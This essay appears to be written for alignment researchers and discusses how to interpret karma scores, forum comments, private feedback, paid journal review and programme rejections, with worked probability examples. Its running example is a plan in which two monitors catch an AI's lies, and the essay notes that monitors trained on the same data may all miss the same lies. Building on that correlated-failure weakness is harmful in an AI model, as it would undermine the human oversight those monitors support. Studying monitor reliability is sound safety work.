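Suppose the post has 40 karma from 60 votes. Every upvote adds at least 1 point, so 60 upvotes would have produced at least 60 karma. Some readers must have downvoted, but the totals don't show how many, because votes differ in weight. If every upvote added 1 point, there could have been ten downvotes worth 1 point each, or three worth 9, 7 and 1 points.

When a post's score falls, the author may have a few experienced critics or a larger number of mildly disappointed readers. Keeping a record of the score and the vote count helps distinguish the two. If the post goes from 49 points and 59 votes to 40 points and 60 votes within an hour, one person has almost certainly cast a 9-point downvote. If the score drops by a point or two at a time, more people are unhappy. If it levels off at 40 while people keep reading, some of them may think 40 is about right.

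Readers may also disagree about what the post claims. A researcher who had co-written a post arguing that quantum computing wasn't worth exploring told Shimi that people kept asking him why he thought it was useful for alignment. The score then combines reactions to two different conclusions, and the author will find out only by asking readers what they thought the post concluded.

### A high score and no technical comment

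If a post has 150 karma and thirty friendly comments, but none mention its multiplication step, there are at least three possible explanations. Readers may have checked the step and found nothing wrong, nobody may have checked it, or someone may have noticed a problem and kept quiet, as one expert did with the popular post about Botvinick's experiments.

The comments usually contain some clues about whether readers have examined the post's calculation. A reader who asks how the researcher trained the second monitor is probably wondering whether the two monitors fail independently. If everyone is discussing what the plan would cost or which company should try it first, they are taking the calculation for granted, so their enthusiasm isn't evidence that it's correct.

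She can also ask people to attack a particular claim. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, told Shimi that most forum posts explore unfinished ideas and that readers should treat them gently. But sometimes he is confident in a claim and wants people to try hard to refute it. He listed five such posts of his own, each with the invitation "Come at me bro". The researcher could do the same for the independence assumption in her two-monitor post. If three specialists reply that they tried to break it and failed, she has learned far more than she would from another 50 upvotes. She learns nothing new if nobody replies.

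### A low score with a detailed objection

Suppose instead that the post has −3 karma and one long comment, in which a reader argues that both monitors learned from the same data and will miss the same lies. The commenter may be right, and the argument may have persuaded voters. A mistaken argument may also have persuaded them because it sounded expert, or they may have disliked the post's tone before the comment appeared. If she knows when the score fell, she can at least rule out the comment as the cause of any downvotes that came before it.

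But she doesn't need to explain the votes, because she can test the objection. She runs both monitors on 1,000 known lies, and each misses 100. If they fail independently, about 10 lies should get past both, give or take about 3. If they miss exactly the same lies, all 100 will. A count of 12 would mean that the commenter was wrong about these monitors, whatever the post's score, and a count of 80 would mean that her plan fails. She can learn more about whether her work is correct from a score of −3 with this comment than from a score of 150 without it.

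### How much should a score change her mind?

How much a researcher should update on a high score depends on how much more often sound posts get one than unsound posts do. Nobody has measured this for alignment posts, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts are sound, meaning their main argument holds up. Half of the sound posts and 30% of the unsound ones reach high karma. A careful checker passes 90% of the sound posts and, because some errors are hard to find, 30% of the unsound ones.

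| Result | Sound posts | Unsound posts | Chance that a post with this result is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| High karma | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| No high karma | 15 | 49 | 23% |
| Checker passes it | 27 | 21 | 56% |
| Checker rejects it | 3 | 49 | 6% |

Of the 36 posts with high karma, 15 are sound, so high karma raises the chance that a post is sound from 30% to 15/36, or about 42%. A pass from the checker raises it to 27/48, or about 56%. Both rows include 21 unsound posts, so the checker's pass is stronger evidence only because the checker misses fewer sound posts.

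Karma and a checker's verdict differ much more when the result is negative. Failing to get high karma lowers the chance that a post is sound only from 30% to 23%, because half of all sound posts don't get high karma either. A rejection from the checker lowers it to 6%. For an author who can get only one careful reading, that reading is therefore most useful for finding out that she is wrong.

A low score is even weaker evidence for specialist work. Suppose the audience is so small that only 10% of sound posts and 6% of unsound ones reach high karma. A high score still raises the chance that a post is sound to 42%, because the ratio between the two rates is the same as before. But 27 of the 30 sound posts and about 66 of the 70 unsound ones now score low, so the chance that a low-scoring post is sound is 29%, almost the same as the 30% before anyone voted.

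High karma could even be evidence that a post is unsound. If unsound posts tended to reach more hopeful conclusions and 40% of them got high karma, compared with 30% of sound posts, a high score would lower the chance that a post is sound from 30% to about 24%. There is no particular reason to think this is true of alignment posts in general, but an author whose post promises an easy solution to a frightening problem might consider the possibility.

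If her post gets high karma and also passes the checker, the chance rises to about 68%, assuming the checker's mistakes are independent of the voters'. A checker who has already seen the 150 points may be less careful, and a pass would then raise the chance by less, so it makes sense to send the checker the draft before posting it.

### How votes change authors

Votes may also affect what an author writes next. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) examined this using about 42 million comments and 140 million votes from March 2012 to August 2013 on four news sites: CNN, Breitbart (politics), IGN (gaming) and Allkpop (Korean entertainment).

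They first asked 66 online workers how they would feel about receiving various numbers of upvotes and downvotes. The share of upvotes among all votes explained 92% of the variation in the answers, so they used this share to measure feedback. They counted a comment with at least ten votes as positively evaluated if its share was in the top quarter for its site, and as negatively evaluated if it was in the bottom quarter.

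People whose comments get downvotes may simply be worse writers. To account for this, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its text alone. They then paired comments with almost identical predictions, one positively and one negatively evaluated, whose authors had previously written about as much and received similar votes. This gave 35,640 pairs on CNN. The researchers compared each author's comment in the pair with their next three.

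The predicted quality of people's writing fell on all four sites after a negative evaluation, but did not change consistently after a positive one. People commented about 30% more often after a negative evaluation and 20% more often after a positive one, while those who received no feedback commented about 15% less often. The 20% increase doesn't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that positive feedback does not encourage people to write more. In the week after a negative evaluation, people also downvoted others more than before.

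This is a careful study, but nobody assigned the votes at random, and matching can itself cause a decline. On CNN, the average predicted share before matching was 0.810 for negatively evaluated comments and 0.885 for positively evaluated ones. After matching, it was 0.828 in both groups. The matched negative group may therefore have included many comments that were slightly better than their authors' usual standard, and those authors' next three comments would tend to be worse whatever the votes. Matching on past votes should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

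The model predicted a comment's quality from pairs of adjacent words, and its predictions explained about a quarter of the variation in human ratings of whether a comment was good to read. A fall in predicted quality means that people wrote in ways that usually earn fewer upvotes, which doesn't mean they made more mistakes.

News commenters resemble researchers only in part. The matched CNN comments averaged 30 words, and a commenter upset by downvotes can write three more in ten minutes. A researcher may spend a month on her next post and has professional reasons to get it right. On Breitbart, a comment needed more than about 96% positive votes to stay out of the bottom quarter. LessWrong authors don't see that percentage, so they may not notice mild disapproval. But commenters and researchers both get anonymous votes without reasons, and researchers can resent downvotes too.

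Two of the results still seem worth taking seriously. People who got no response wrote less, and an unknown researcher usually gets no response. On CNN's site, after an author received a negative evaluation, their next comments in the same thread got a share of upvotes 48 percentage points lower than a model predicted from their text. The researchers warn that a better model might shrink this gap. If something similar happens on LessWrong, an author who has already annoyed the readers of a thread learns little from the scores of her later replies there.

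Cheng and colleagues left the study of written feedback to future research, so their results don't show whether a downvoted author improves when someone explains what was wrong.

### Comments from specialists in private

The quickest way to get an explanation is to send a draft to someone qualified. Shimi wrote that he got no feedback on 99% of what he published on the Alignment Forum, but always got some useful remarks when he shared a document privately and asked for them. He therefore decided to post nothing there until he had collected all the comments he could, though he would have preferred a public discussion.

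He thought the difference came from obligation, since someone who receives a document knows the author is waiting, while forum readers can leave the commenting to others. He had recently spent a couple of hours commenting on a colleague's 25-page draft but hadn't given anyone decent feedback on the forum for some time. He added that people who share a draft are clearly asking for criticism, which isn't always obvious from a post.

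Shimi found it awkward to ask for feedback after publishing a post. The people whose opinions he wanted read the forum regularly, so they might have already chosen not to comment. One user suggested sending them the link as soon as he posted. Shimi agreed that this would solve part of the problem but still found it pushy. Another user suggested telling them that their comments would help with a follow-up or a talk, if that was true.

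All of this works much better for someone with friends in the field, and Shimi felt bad about relying on a method that newcomers couldn't use. A newcomer can still write to a stranger, and she's probably more likely to get an answer if she asks about one step instead of a whole paper. A specialist can answer a question like "Can I multiply these two rates if both monitors learned from the same data?" in a minute.

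### Three volunteers review the Alignment Forum

Shimi also tried to provide public feedback by starting a series called *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret. They wanted to find out what peer review for alignment might look like. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it had no official status.

For the first review, *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, the three read Daniel Kokotajlo's post about when AI might transform the world. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. Kokotajlo described five systems that someone might build with a trillion times as much computing power, and argued that at least one would probably be transformative.

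The reviewers summarised the post and first judged it on its own assumptions. They found the five scenarios worrying and broadly accepted what followed from them. But they thought the post depended on the claim that such an enormous increase could happen soon, which Kokotajlo hadn't defended. They also wanted him to explain more of the material he had only linked to, though they admitted they hadn't studied in full the long report behind his figures.

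Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the *Review* that he didn't make that claim or believe it. His argument was about probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that twelve more orders of magnitude would be enough for transformative AI and a 20% chance that six would. If they raise the 50% to 80% because of the scenarios and keep the proportions the same, the chance for six rises from 20% to 32%. Six orders of magnitude might arrive fairly soon, so they would then expect transformative AI sooner.

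Shimi conceded that he had misread a key sentence, but then asked why showing that a project is possible with a trillion dollars should make anyone more confident that it is possible with a million. Another participant explained that keeping the proportions the same is wrong when evidence that existing methods would work at a huge scale has no bearing on whether a new idea makes a small scale sufficient. Kokotajlo agreed that his post hadn't said how to spread the probability within the twelve orders of magnitude.

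He therefore learned that three attentive readers had misunderstood his main premise, and he saw which missing step still bothered them after he corrected the misunderstanding. He could not have learned either from a score. The reviewers' first verdict was partly wrong, but it became useful because he could answer it.

Perret wrote the second review, on Abram Demski's research agenda "Learning Normativity", in June 2021, about four months after the project began. At that pace, three people could review only a tiny fraction of the forum's posts.

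### Paid reviewers and published summaries

The Alignment Journal hopes to get detailed reviews more reliably by paying for them. In its April 2026 plans, it proposed paying $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible formula, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review came in before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600.

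For each accepted paper, a reviewer also writes a public account of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The journal's founders tried these "reviewer abstracts" on papers from ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and expected disputes with authors, but there were very few. In one abstract, Daniel Herrmann explained that Abram Demski's theorems about a decision theory rested on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed. He still recommended the paper to people interested in that theory. An anonymous reviewer called another paper's main result a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known work. Readers can learn from these abstracts what kind of contribution each paper makes, which they couldn't learn from a score.

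The journal opened submissions to everyone on 22 October 2026, and by then it had renamed the abstracts "review summaries" (Alignment Journal). Its homepage then listed four papers under review and none published, and it had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted for them. One of the four is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even though the reviewers may be misaligned, a question close to the two-monitor problem. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, an account of the journal's forerunner, set a target of two months or less for reviews. Even at that speed, a paper submitted on opening day would not get a decision until late December. So far, the evidence that the summaries can be informative comes from the conference trial rather than from the journal.

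An independent researcher can submit to the Alignment Journal without an academic position, and the journal plans to charge no fees. It requires a preprint in a standard repository under the author's name, so a LessWrong post isn't enough. The paper should also make a claim that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, such as a theorem or a safety protocol with an analysed guarantee. A corrected two-monitor paper that worked out how much shared training data weakens the guarantee might qualify. The journal names the papers it is reviewing, so other people may be able to infer that it rejected one.

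Language models offer a much cheaper check. In a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, each of 22,977 submissions received one AI-written review for less than $1 a paper, according to the Alignment Journal's survey of automated review. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and the AI's lead in finding technical errors was one of the largest. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had raised concerns that humans would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed things that humans would notice. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and importance and tended to nitpick.

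Such a review should be good at finding the two-monitor error, because the error comes from an unstated assumption in a line of arithmetic. A researcher with no contacts can ask for this check before she posts, then verify each complaint. She would still need to discuss with people who know the field whether her question was worth asking.

### One rejection is weak evidence

Even careful evaluations are noisy. NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same papers, though they were judging finished work in an established field. Someone assessing a new alignment researcher may have only one post and a short application to go on, in a field whose experts disagree about which problems matter. Nobody seems to have measured how often two assessors of newcomers reach the same decision, but they probably agree no more often than the committees did.

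Journals also reject papers for reasons other than quality. The Alignment Journal turns away most benchmark papers, many research agendas and surveys without deep synthesis before any reviewer sees them, so it could reject an accurate survey. *Global priorities*, which argues for reforming academic publishing, calls journal outcomes "very noisy signals" because success also seems to depend on connections, presentation and a clever choice of where to submit. In its plans, the Alignment Journal rejects detailed numerical ratings on the ground that peer review can't justify so much precision.

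Another invented example shows how little one rejection should count. Suppose a training programme accepts 30% of applicants who would become good researchers and 10% of those who wouldn't. An applicant who thought she had a 50% chance of becoming a good researcher should lower it to 44% after a rejection (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9)), because the programme rejects most good applicants too. An acceptance would raise it to 75%.

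Five rejections from programmes that judged her independently would lower the figure to about 22%, so she shouldn't dismiss a long run of them as bad luck. But if she sent all five the same two-monitor post, they may all have turned her down for the same faulty multiplication. In that case she has learned of only one mistake, and it would be sensible to fix it and apply with something else.
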